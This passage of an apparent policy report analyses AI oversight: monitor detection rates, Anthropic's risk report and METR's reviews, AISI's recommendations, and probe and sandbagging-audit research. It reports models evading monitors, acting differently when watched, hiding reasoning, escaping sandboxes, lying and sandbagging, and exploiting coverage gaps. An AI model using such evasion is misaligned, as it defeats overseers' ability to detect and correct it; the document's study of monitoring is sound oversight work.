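Both rates came with a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, which would produce about 1,425 false alarms over 95,000 monitored runs. Reviewers would have to find at most nine or ten genuine cases among them. At ten minutes per alarm, checking the false alarms would take nearly 240 hours. The company could reduce this work by making the monitor less sensitive, but that would also lower the detection rate, so detection rates are only comparable at the same false-alarm rate.

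The formula also assumes that agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored runs. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour according to whether a monitor is watching, so that assumption may be too optimistic. If half of the ten bad runs fell in the unmonitored 5 per cent of runs, a monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate would miss 5.5 of them instead of 1.45. The company's coverage and detection figures would be the same in both cases.

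AISI's December results don't include a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use (*p*), so nobody can use them to calculate how many cases monitoring would actually miss. A safety case can still give the share of bad runs that would go undetected.

### What a clean record proves

Companies have some evidence about *p* from their own experience. If thousands of runs have passed without a flag, serious misbehaviour is presumably rare, but how rare they can infer it to be depends on how well the monitor detects it.

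Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 independent runs, the monitor covered all of them and it raised no flags. Leaving false alarms aside, each run has a probability *p·d* of producing a flag, since the agent has to misbehave and the monitor has to notice. The probability of no flags in *n* runs is therefore (1 − *p·d*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*n·p·d*). Statisticians conventionally rule out values of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. Because e^(−3) is almost exactly 5 per cent, the limit falls where *n·p·d* equals 3, so the approximate 95 per cent upper bound is:

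*p* = 3 / (*n·d*)

If the monitor detects 90 per cent of misbehaviour, the 3,000 clean runs rule out misbehaviour rates above about 1 in 900. If it detects 45 per cent, they rule out only rates above 1 in 450, and the company would need 6,000 clean runs to rule out rates above 1 in 900.

| Detection rate | Bad runs missed, out of 10, at 95% coverage | Upper bound on misbehaviour after 3,000 clean, fully covered runs | Clean runs needed to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 |
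|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 1.45 | 1 in 900 | About 33,000 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 1 in 600 | 50,000 |
| 45% | 5.7 | 1 in 450 | About 67,000 |

These bounds are loose even when the monitor is good. A rate of 1 in 900 would mean about 111 bad runs in the next 100,000, and 1 in 450 would mean about 222. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero, but the clean record alone isn't enough to show that. A company might accept such a bound for minor mistakes, but it would need far more evidence than 3,000 runs with no detections for something like the theft of a model, where one success is a disaster.

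The calculation also needs a value for *d*, which the company can't get from the record, because a monitor that never detects anything will also produce a clean one. The company has to measure *d* separately, with synthetic attacks, and any flaw in that test affects the bound. The measurement may also go out of date. If the company measured 90 per cent on last year's model, but the new one is harder to monitor and the true detection rate is 45 per cent, the company will believe it has ruled out rates above 1 in 900 when it has ruled out only those above 1 in 450. AISI's evidence that newer models are better at getting past monitors is a good reason to repeat the measurement for every model.

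The argument also assumes independence, which can easily fail in real use. The company may learn little from three thousand repairs to similar billing programs about what the agent would do if it came across an administrator's password. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a version of this problem among its limitations: some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, and be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

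### Adding a second monitor

A company that distrusts one monitor might add another. If each misses 10 per cent of bad runs and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they share the same blind spots, however, the second monitor will miss the same runs as the first, and the company will still miss 10 per cent.

Real pairs of monitors probably fall between these two cases. Suppose that 5 per cent of bad runs look innocent to any monitor, and that each monitor independently misses about another 5 per cent. Each monitor then misses about 10 per cent, and the two together miss about 5.3 per cent. Adding a third or fourth monitor of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining misses come from the shared 5 per cent.

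Two monitors are likely to share blind spots, since they may be built on the same company's models and have learned from much the same data. They also usually read the same transcript, so neither can see a step that the agent never wrote down. A monitor that reads actions and one that reads reasoning use different evidence, and they complement each other when an agent does something that looks ordinary but explains its real purpose in writing. If the agent can keep that purpose out of its reasoning, both monitors will tend to fail on the same runs, those in which the actions look ordinary. Testing each monitor alone would not reveal this, so a safety case that relies on two monitors should report how often both miss the same attack.

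### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's August report is the most detailed published argument of this kind. It covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in these models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, notes that the rating had risen from "very low".

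The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate the models and limit what they do. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic had found no sign of severe hidden misalignment, and it finds this reassuring because it believes the models could not have hidden such misalignment. In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic has a clean record and argues that *d* is high enough for that record to count as evidence.

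For reversible harms from its internal use of the models, Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to cause such harm would probably try more than once. Many of the attempts would be monitored, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic could then limit the damage. This can make even a mediocre monitor useful. If monitors cover 95 per cent of attempts and detect 60 per cent of those they cover, the company has a 57 per cent chance of catching a single attempt but a 98.5 per cent chance of catching at least one of five.

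Again, that figure holds only if the attempts are independent. Once an agent has found a gap in coverage, using it five times is no harder than using it once. Relying on repeated attempts also gives no protection against a harm that is irreversible the first time, and Anthropic makes a separate claim for those threats.

METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was low. They agree with Anthropic on this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out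 of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, had no opportunity to test the monitors for their review, and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review, so METR's criticisms are probably not softer than it intended.

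So Anthropic and METR reached the same rating for different reasons, and those reasons determine how long the rating will last. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it hardly matters yet that monitors might miss an attempt. Once a model is capable enough to succeed, the safety case has to rely on the monitors or on the model's good intentions.

The change could be abrupt. Suppose that 14.5 per cent of harmful attempts get past the monitor, as in the example with 90 per cent detection, and that the model is skilled enough to succeed in only 1 in 100 of those. About 1 attempt in 690 then ends in serious harm. If a later model succeeds half the time once it is past the monitor, the figure rises to about 1 in 14. If the detection rate also falls to 60 per cent, it rises to more than 1 in 5.

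Most of that increase comes from the model's greater skill, and better monitoring could not undo it. To get back to 1 in 690, the company would have to let through only 0.29 per cent of attempts, but with 95 per cent coverage, 5 per cent of attempts are not monitored. The company would have to extend coverage to almost everything, or reduce what the agent can reach so that a skilled attempt still fails.

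Better monitors could offset part of the loss, since a company can use its newest model for monitoring as well as for other work. But a newer model is not always a better monitor. Astra, for example, was no better than GPT-5.5 at judging actions alone.

The argument from limited capabilities already appears to be getting harder to make. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the rud.is commentary, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations in this area have saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show where their abilities end. A company can't use a saturated test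 to show that a model is unable to do something.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. AISI's December tests included Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's July cut-off excludes, and showed that it was better than earlier models at escaping a sandbox unnoticed. Anthropic needs new evidence to extend its claim to this model, though the result doesn't refute the claim about the July models.

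The wording of such claims makes them hard to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about their safety practices are too general to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the field most needs far more published evidence, so that outside scientists can form their own view. Anthropic's report has this problem of wording, since one of its main claims is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". In the worked example, the company catches 85.5 per cent of bad runs with the better monitor and 57 per cent with the worse one. Most readers would accept "likely" for either rate, although the worse monitor misses three times as many bad runs.

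## What the institute recommends and what authority it has

The texts AISI published on 2 December 2026 mainly add evidence for advice it had already given developers. On 21 May, in the post that accompanied *Loss of Oversight*, AISI said developers could measure how exposed they are to a loss of oversight, preserve the oversight they already have, and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks. On 12 October it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier AI companies most urgently need. AISI cannot enforce any of this advice, and it relies on the companies it advises for access to their models.

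The May recommendations are AISI's own. Taylor and colleagues drew on interviews with experts but warned that those experts do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. In summary form, the recommendations are also quite general, so a developer has some freedom in how to follow them.

### Measuring what oversight depends on

This recommendation addresses a risk AISI raised in May, that a company will lose some oversight without noticing. The company can't detect the loss from the number of alerts, because a fall could mean either that agents are behaving better or that the monitor is catching less.

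A developer could run the same tests on every new model, and at several points while training it. The abilities that AISI measures are a sensible place to start: solving problems without written steps, keeping content out of the reasoning, recognising tests and getting past a monitor. AISI's May post also lists communication between AI systems among the things overseers can examine, along with a model's internal computations, chain of thought and actions. A company whose agents work in teams would therefore also check whether people can still follow the agents' messages to one another.

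The company needs more tests to detect a smaller change. Suppose its monitor caught 90 per cent of staged attacks by the last model. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change), it would need about 30 staged attacks per model to detect a fall to 60 per cent, but about 680 per model to detect a fall to 85 per cent. A slow decline over several models is therefore easy to miss unless the company compares each model with one from several generations earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

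A company could show that it had followed this recommendation by publishing results for successive models, since a figure for the newest model alone wouldn't reveal a shift. Changing the tests can also change the scores, and better prompts made a large difference to some models' scores in June. The company would therefore have to keep the tests fixed or rerun any new version on its older models. An outside assessor could then repeat some of the tests.

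This is probably the least burdensome of the three recommendations. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, but it does not make the model slower or less capable. The main drawback is that a company that insisted on complete results would sometimes have to postpone a release, since AISI ran out of time to finish its tests of both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Preserving readable reasoning

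Developers can lose readable reasoning through decisions they make for other reasons, as Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025. Overseers would then lose a way to catch misbehaviour, along with what Taylor and colleagues consider some of the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act. A sentence in which an agent states its plan leaves much less room for argument about what it was trying to do than a log of its actions might.

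A developer could preserve this evidence by not grading the reasoning text during training, avoiding designs that let a model reason at length without text, and keeping its agents' memories in writing. Taylor and colleagues expect that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their own internal settings between sessions. Either would make it harder for an investigator to work out what an agent had learned from earlier tasks.

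To show that it had done this, a company would train a model with and without each new training method before adopting it, measure both models' monitorability, and record the difference and the reasons for its decision. The most convincing record would include a change the company rejected because of its effect on monitoring, since a company that accepted every change might have run the comparisons and ignored them.

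Preserving monitorability can make a model less capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that forgoes an algorithmic change that would slightly increase capability but make the reasoning much less legible. The Forum also treats monitorability as one consideration among several. Process supervision, which rewards a model for its reasoning steps as well as its answer, might improve safety. The Forum accepts that future research may favour this method even though training the reasoning text harms monitoring.

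Some of the loss is also beyond a developer's practical control. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how stages of development affect two of the abilities AISI measures, unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

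A developer can turn down a particular architecture, but it can hardly refuse to lower perplexity, because predicting text well is the aim of pretraining. The OpenAI researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues similarly write of preserving existing oversight "for longer", which suggests that they expect to delay its loss rather than prevent it.

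Competition makes it harder for companies to keep their models monitorable voluntarily. Suppose a new architecture would make a model 3 per cent better at paid work but much harder to monitor. A company that rejects it bears the whole commercial loss, while a rival that adopts it gains customers and everyone shares the risk of an accident. Each company might be willing to forgo the change if the others did too. Advice alone can't assure a company that they will, but a common standard with outside checks might.

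### Investing in fallbacks

AISI's third recommendation follows from the limits of the second. Readable reasoning will probably become less useful, so developers need other evidence to replace it. The candidates include white-box methods, which examine a model's internal computations, and training that makes models more honest about what they have done. Taylor and colleagues considered none of the candidates mature enough in May. Developers were beginning to use the simplest white-box methods in some products, but the more advanced ones were still experimental. Many of the experts thought developers could make honesty training a central part of oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether models would stay honest outside the training environment.

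A developer could begin by running a fallback method alongside its existing monitor on the same agents. Starting early would let researchers check the fallback method's verdicts against a model's written reasoning while that reasoning is still informative. If the method indicates that an agent is hiding something, they can look for signs of this in the reasoning. Once the reasoning stops being informative, they will have lost one of their best ways of finding out whether the fallback method works.

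A company's spending on such research would be weak evidence that it had a usable fallback. The new method's catch rate on staged attacks that the existing monitors miss would be better evidence.

Fallbacks don't have to make the model less capable, but they require skilled researchers and computing power that the developer could otherwise use to improve its products. Some also require access to the model's internal computations while it runs. Developers have this access to their own models, but customers who use a model over the internet generally don't, so they would have to rely on the developer for this monitoring.

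### The October practices

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* after a speech by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 22 September. In it, Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI said more specifically that new practices were needed because rapid progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and because risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

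This changes where monitoring has to happen. The May advice is mostly about the properties of models. The October text is about the organisations that build them and the period before a model's public release, when the company's own agents may already be writing code, running experiments and handling credentials. A company would miss this period if it monitored its customers' use of finished models but not its own staff's use of unfinished ones.

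A developer that wanted to address this weakness would extend monitoring to its internal agents and training runs. It could show this with coverage figures and the results of staged attacks for each kind of internal use. GovAI has asked companies to report these figures.

Monitoring on this scale is expensive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model can call tools, alongside its internal monitoring, and reported a "significant compute cost". Monitoring can also slow the agent down. If a monitor takes two seconds to approve each step before it runs, a job of 200 steps takes nearly seven minutes longer. A company can avoid most of that delay by checking only the riskier steps in advance and reviewing the rest afterwards, but it will then discover some harm only after it has happened.

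AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published a list of practices in the same month. The Center is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and AISI names it as one of its partners. It wrote the list with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They range from preparing for an incident to reporting it. One practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and a separate one is to validate and secure the monitors.

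The American authors also define the "control incidents" they want organisations to prevent. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the rules or safeguards that define its task or ensure human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, because somebody directed the agent. AISI's own incident in July appears to meet the definition, since the agents attacked real people and organisations that were not part of their task.

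AISI's response to that incident gives some idea of how much time and effort such practices take. While its riskiest cyber evaluations were on hold, it reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments, and added monitoring and internet controls. Several AISI teams worked on this with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its evaluations about two months after the incident, when it had finished what it described as the first phase of this work. Two months without its riskiest tests is a serious interruption for a research body. A company in a hurry to release a model might find such a delay harder to accept, which is a reason to build the monitoring before an incident.

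### What the December texts add

In the abstract of their December report, Taylor and colleagues present findings and ask nothing of developers. AISI says its blog post covers what it found, what others are reporting and what this means for oversight. It describes its primer as an introduction that includes how best practice can help. A developer looking for AISI's requests should therefore start with the May and October texts.

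The case for those requests grew stronger in December. In May it rested largely on forecasts, but AISI now has measurements. The recommendation to measure is now easier to defend because AISI has done it on several companies' models and learned something it did not expect. Fallbacks are also more urgent, since there may be less time to develop them than the forecast implied.

The December results affect the advice on preservation less clearly. They show that models have become better at unwritten reasoning, but not which of a developer's choices caused this. OpenAI's research on training is more useful for identifying those choices, although it also relies on indirect measures. AISI found that an action-only monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escape attempts, which is also a reason to keep improving ordinary monitors while the fallbacks are being developed.

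### The letter to the Prime Minister

Three days before the December report, AISI gave the Prime Minister a broader warning in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to the government's page, the letter is dated 29 November and the Prime Minister's Office published it on the 30th.

Burnham read two passages aloud that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs that questions the Prime Minister (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In one, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the other, they wrote that they believed, while remaining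 highly uncertain, that AI systems might progress "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that serious harm could follow.

A third passage is more closely related to monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The article also attributes to the letter the claim that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The committee transcript shows that this was Burnham's own comment, made between the two quotations, and it is less cautious than the directors' wording.

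The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) mixes a summary of the figures in the letter with its author's opinions. According to the post, OpenAI reported that for each day one of its researchers works, that researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR estimated from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

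The amount of work to check grows with the number of agents, while the number of people who can check it grows slowly if at all. The blog reports that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automatic monitoring had flagged about 100,000 transcripts, of which people reviewed around 50, or one in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reviewing 50 transcripts takes about one working day, while reviewing all 100,000 would take roughly ten people a year of full-time work. Automatic filters may have correctly dismissed most of the unreviewed transcripts, but GovAI has said that outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's published figures whether the filters also dismissed genuine cases.

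The blog reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, missed 19 per cent of known violations as a monitor, and 51 per cent when it could also read the monitored model's reasoning. This is puzzling because reading the reasoning had helped a great deal in the independent team's test of GPT-6 Astra. An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, especially if it includes plausible excuses like those Mythos 5 gave in July. But the blog may also have swapped the two figures, so this result is weak evidence that reading an agent's reasoning makes a monitor worse.

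Burnham responded with four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it out of the hands of bad actors. The first principle depends directly on monitorability, because people can't stop an action they don't know about.

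The government also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget. That money covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it is for work like AISI's.

### Advice without legal force

AISI is not a regulator. In October it described its role as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort, not imposing requirements. Britain has no comprehensive AI law that would make AISI's recommendations binding. On 30 November the government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but a company can refuse such a request without breaking any rule.

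The government has promised a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres within its scope, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office describes the Bill as a way to protect services from attack. It might cover the data centre where an AI model runs, but it would not set rules for how the model's developer monitors an agent.

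AISI's influence therefore depends on persuasion. In a factsheet on an earlier AISI report, the UK government said that AISI's findings inform policy and day-to-day engagement with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. It credited this work with strengthening safeguards and helping companies make release decisions. Private engagement can be effective, because a company may fix a fault more readily if a trusted tester reports it quietly. But outsiders can't easily judge how effective it is, since they seldom see what AISI recommended in a particular case or how the company responded.

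Publicity gives AISI some further leverage. After OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew attention to them on LinkedIn, writing that Astra had capabilities that could help it avoid detection by monitoring systems, The Stack reported. Such comments can embarrass a company or alert its customers, but they don't delay a release, and OpenAI went ahead with Astra.

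Technical standards could eventually give the advice more weight. In October AISI hoped that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". Seven weeks later, the Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Burnham wants the G20 to agree what he calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. He conceded, according to The Straits Times, that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November to act.

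A standard is still voluntary unless something such as a law, a government contract or an insurer's conditions requires companies to follow it. But it would make the May recommendations easier to check. At present, two companies can both claim to measure monitorability while using different tests, prompts and false alarm rates. If they had to use the same method, a buyer or a government could compare the results, and a company that gave up a little capability to preserve readable reasoning could show the benefit.

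In the US, the ten practices from NIST and its partners are also voluntary. But the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI that it is not publishing, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In August, US senators asked the administration to clarify its policy within 30 days, and argued that a rigorous and predictable evaluation process requires legislation. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) gives commercial reasons as well as safety ones. It argues that American companies and their customers need to understand the rules, and that clear standards would encourage them to build and use trusted American models.

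### Access to the models

Because AISI can't demand a model, its evidence depends on what companies choose to provide and how much time they allow. Even a willing company may provide less than AISI needs. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past them. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it had chosen had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version to check their conclusion. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI and its chosen testers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) put it a little too strongly in arguing that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

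In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI at all. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI. Concern was also growing about the secrecy of the American framework. AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations were on hold because of the July incident, but that alone doesn't explain the decision, since AISI tested the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra in the same month.

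AISI's options after such a refusal would depend on the company's reason for it. If the company lacked time before a launch, AISI could hope to test the next model. If it wanted fewer people to handle an unreleased system, AISI might persuade it with better security, which AISI was already working on. If the company's own government wanted priority, AISI could do little, and the British government would have to negotiate with the American one. Even if American officials merely went first in testing each model, AISI would have less time before release, and it had already been short of time in June and September.

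The refusal did not lead to a lasting break. AISI's December report includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, which required considerable access. The table shows how much AISI's access varied over the year.

| When in 2026 | Model | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Tested the safeguards, but could not verify the final version |
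| June | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Tested before release, with too little time for some conclusions |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release, but did not finish testing it as an agent |
| September | Anthropic's latest model at the time | None, because Anthropic declined to submit it |
| By December | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tested a pre-release version with safeguards off |
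| By December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested, including for recognition of tests |

These gaps affect the trends AISI reports as well as its verdicts on individual models. If companies withhold some models, the remaining ones may not be typical. A company might hold back a model it expects to do badly, which would make the industry look better in AISI's results than it is. It might also withhold one for reasons unrelated to safety, which would leave a gap in the series but no particular bias. AISI can't tell how large either effect is without seeing the missing models.

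Testing before release also comes too late to cover a model's earlier use inside the company, and more cooperation of the same kind would not change that. According to ai-monitor's summary, AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. By the time AISI tests a model, the model may already have done a great deal of work inside the company, including on its successor. The October advice partly addresses this by asking companies to manage risks during development. But AISI can't confirm from a pre-release test whether a company's internal monitors were running three months earlier.

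Burnham suggested to the committee that independent experts could work inside the AI companies. They could inspect a company's monitoring while its agents were still working and check its coverage directly. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept principles of this kind. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought intervention was needed. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. The pilot, like AISI's own testing, depends on the company's consent.

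## What can supplement monitors that read actions and reasoning

Since May, AISI has advised developers to invest in fallbacks in case models' actions and written reasoning reveal less in the future. A developer can examine a model's internal computations, audit the model more thoroughly before release, restrict what an agent can reach, and keep records good enough to reconstruct an incident. Restricting access and keeping records are long-established security practices, but some methods for examining internal computations have worked only in experiments.

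### Probes on a model's internal state

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers, called activations, can carry information that never appears in the model's writing. White-box methods check the activations for signs of trouble. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one kind of content from them.

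Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers start with prompts labelled as attacks or harmless requests, run each one through the model and save the activations from a middle layer. To train a linear probe, the most basic kind, they find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for attacks and low for everything else:

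score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The *x* values are the activations averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A standard function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers use a separate set of prompts to choose a threshold, and the system responds whenever the number for a new prompt exceeds it.

Suppose a model had only three activations, and training produced the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A prompt with average activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would score 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, which converts to 0.79. A prompt with averages of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 would score −1.2, which converts to 0.23. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe would flag only the first. Kramár and colleagues set their real threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack,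 because real attacks are rare.

The model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify the same prompt. Kramár and colleagues get the best results by combining the two, with the probe classifying the clear cases and a language model classifying the uncertain ones. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

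Probes, like text monitors, can fail on material that differs from their training examples. One linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts but 99 per cent in very long ones, because averaging over so much harmless text hid the signs of an attack. The researchers' improved probe, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3 per cent of the attacks in long prompts. But it missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had reworked to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent.

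The Gemini probes check what a user asks for. Training a probe to detect an agent's own misconduct is harder because there are few real examples to learn from. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes to recognise lies instead. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something the model had already been told or should have known.

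The team then tested the probes on agents doing ordinary work, which in some runs were also told to complete a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers added a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the answer "no", then "yes", and compared the probe's two scores. If the agent had already started on the side task, "no" was a lie, so the probe should have scored it higher. In the billing example, a probe like this might react after the agent weakened the test, even if the agent did not mention doing so in its written reasoning.

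On one set of tasks, the best probe scored 98.7 per cent on AUROC, the measure AISI used in June, and the best text monitor that read only actions scored 97.7 per cent. On another set, the scores were 98.0 and 97.6 per cent. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of harmless steps. With that limit, for the largest agent from the Qwen family of open models, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

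The comparison doesn't show that probes are better than the best text monitoring. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse because their providers' filters blocked many of the requests. None of the text monitors could read the agent's reasoning, and access to reasoning made a large difference in the independent team's test of GPT-6 Astra.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step is also high for long jobs. If the errors were independent, a harmless job of 200 steps would have an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use. A company could have a text monitor check the probe's alarms, as Google does with uncertain prompts, but the text monitor might dismiss the cases that only the probe could detect.

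Some misbehaviour involves no lie. For example, an agent might delete customer records because it mistook them for temporary files. Some of Mythos 5's attacks in July may also have involved no lie, if the model really believed its excuse that the targets were part of the test.

Probes can, however, distinguish cases that look identical in writing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny that it was doing so. A probe caught 94 per cent of these false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of true ones. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials. The probe apparently responded to what was active in the model at the time, so a clean result in one setting doesn't show that the model is safe in another.

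Other results have been mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could not detect hidden goals, and a study in which white-box methods did not help an AI agent that audits other models. AISI reported in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that its first results were very positive but its probes did worse in later tests.

### Audits before release

Developers audit models before release partly to find out whether the models have dangerous abilities. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, the audit can mislead the developer, who may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. In December 2025, AISI and colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which was a contest between two teams.

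The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so that the researchers could prove these models still had the ability. The other three were honest, though two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' behaviour and activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

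The blue team classified one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing at random would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team reported that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two underperforming models. The team also wrongly suspected Yew of sandbagging, with a stated probability of 95 per cent. Yew was a copy of the small model the team had received as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have overstated its certainty.

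The researchers tried some of the ten methods only after the contest, when they knew the answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed one underperforming model and cast suspicion on honest ones |
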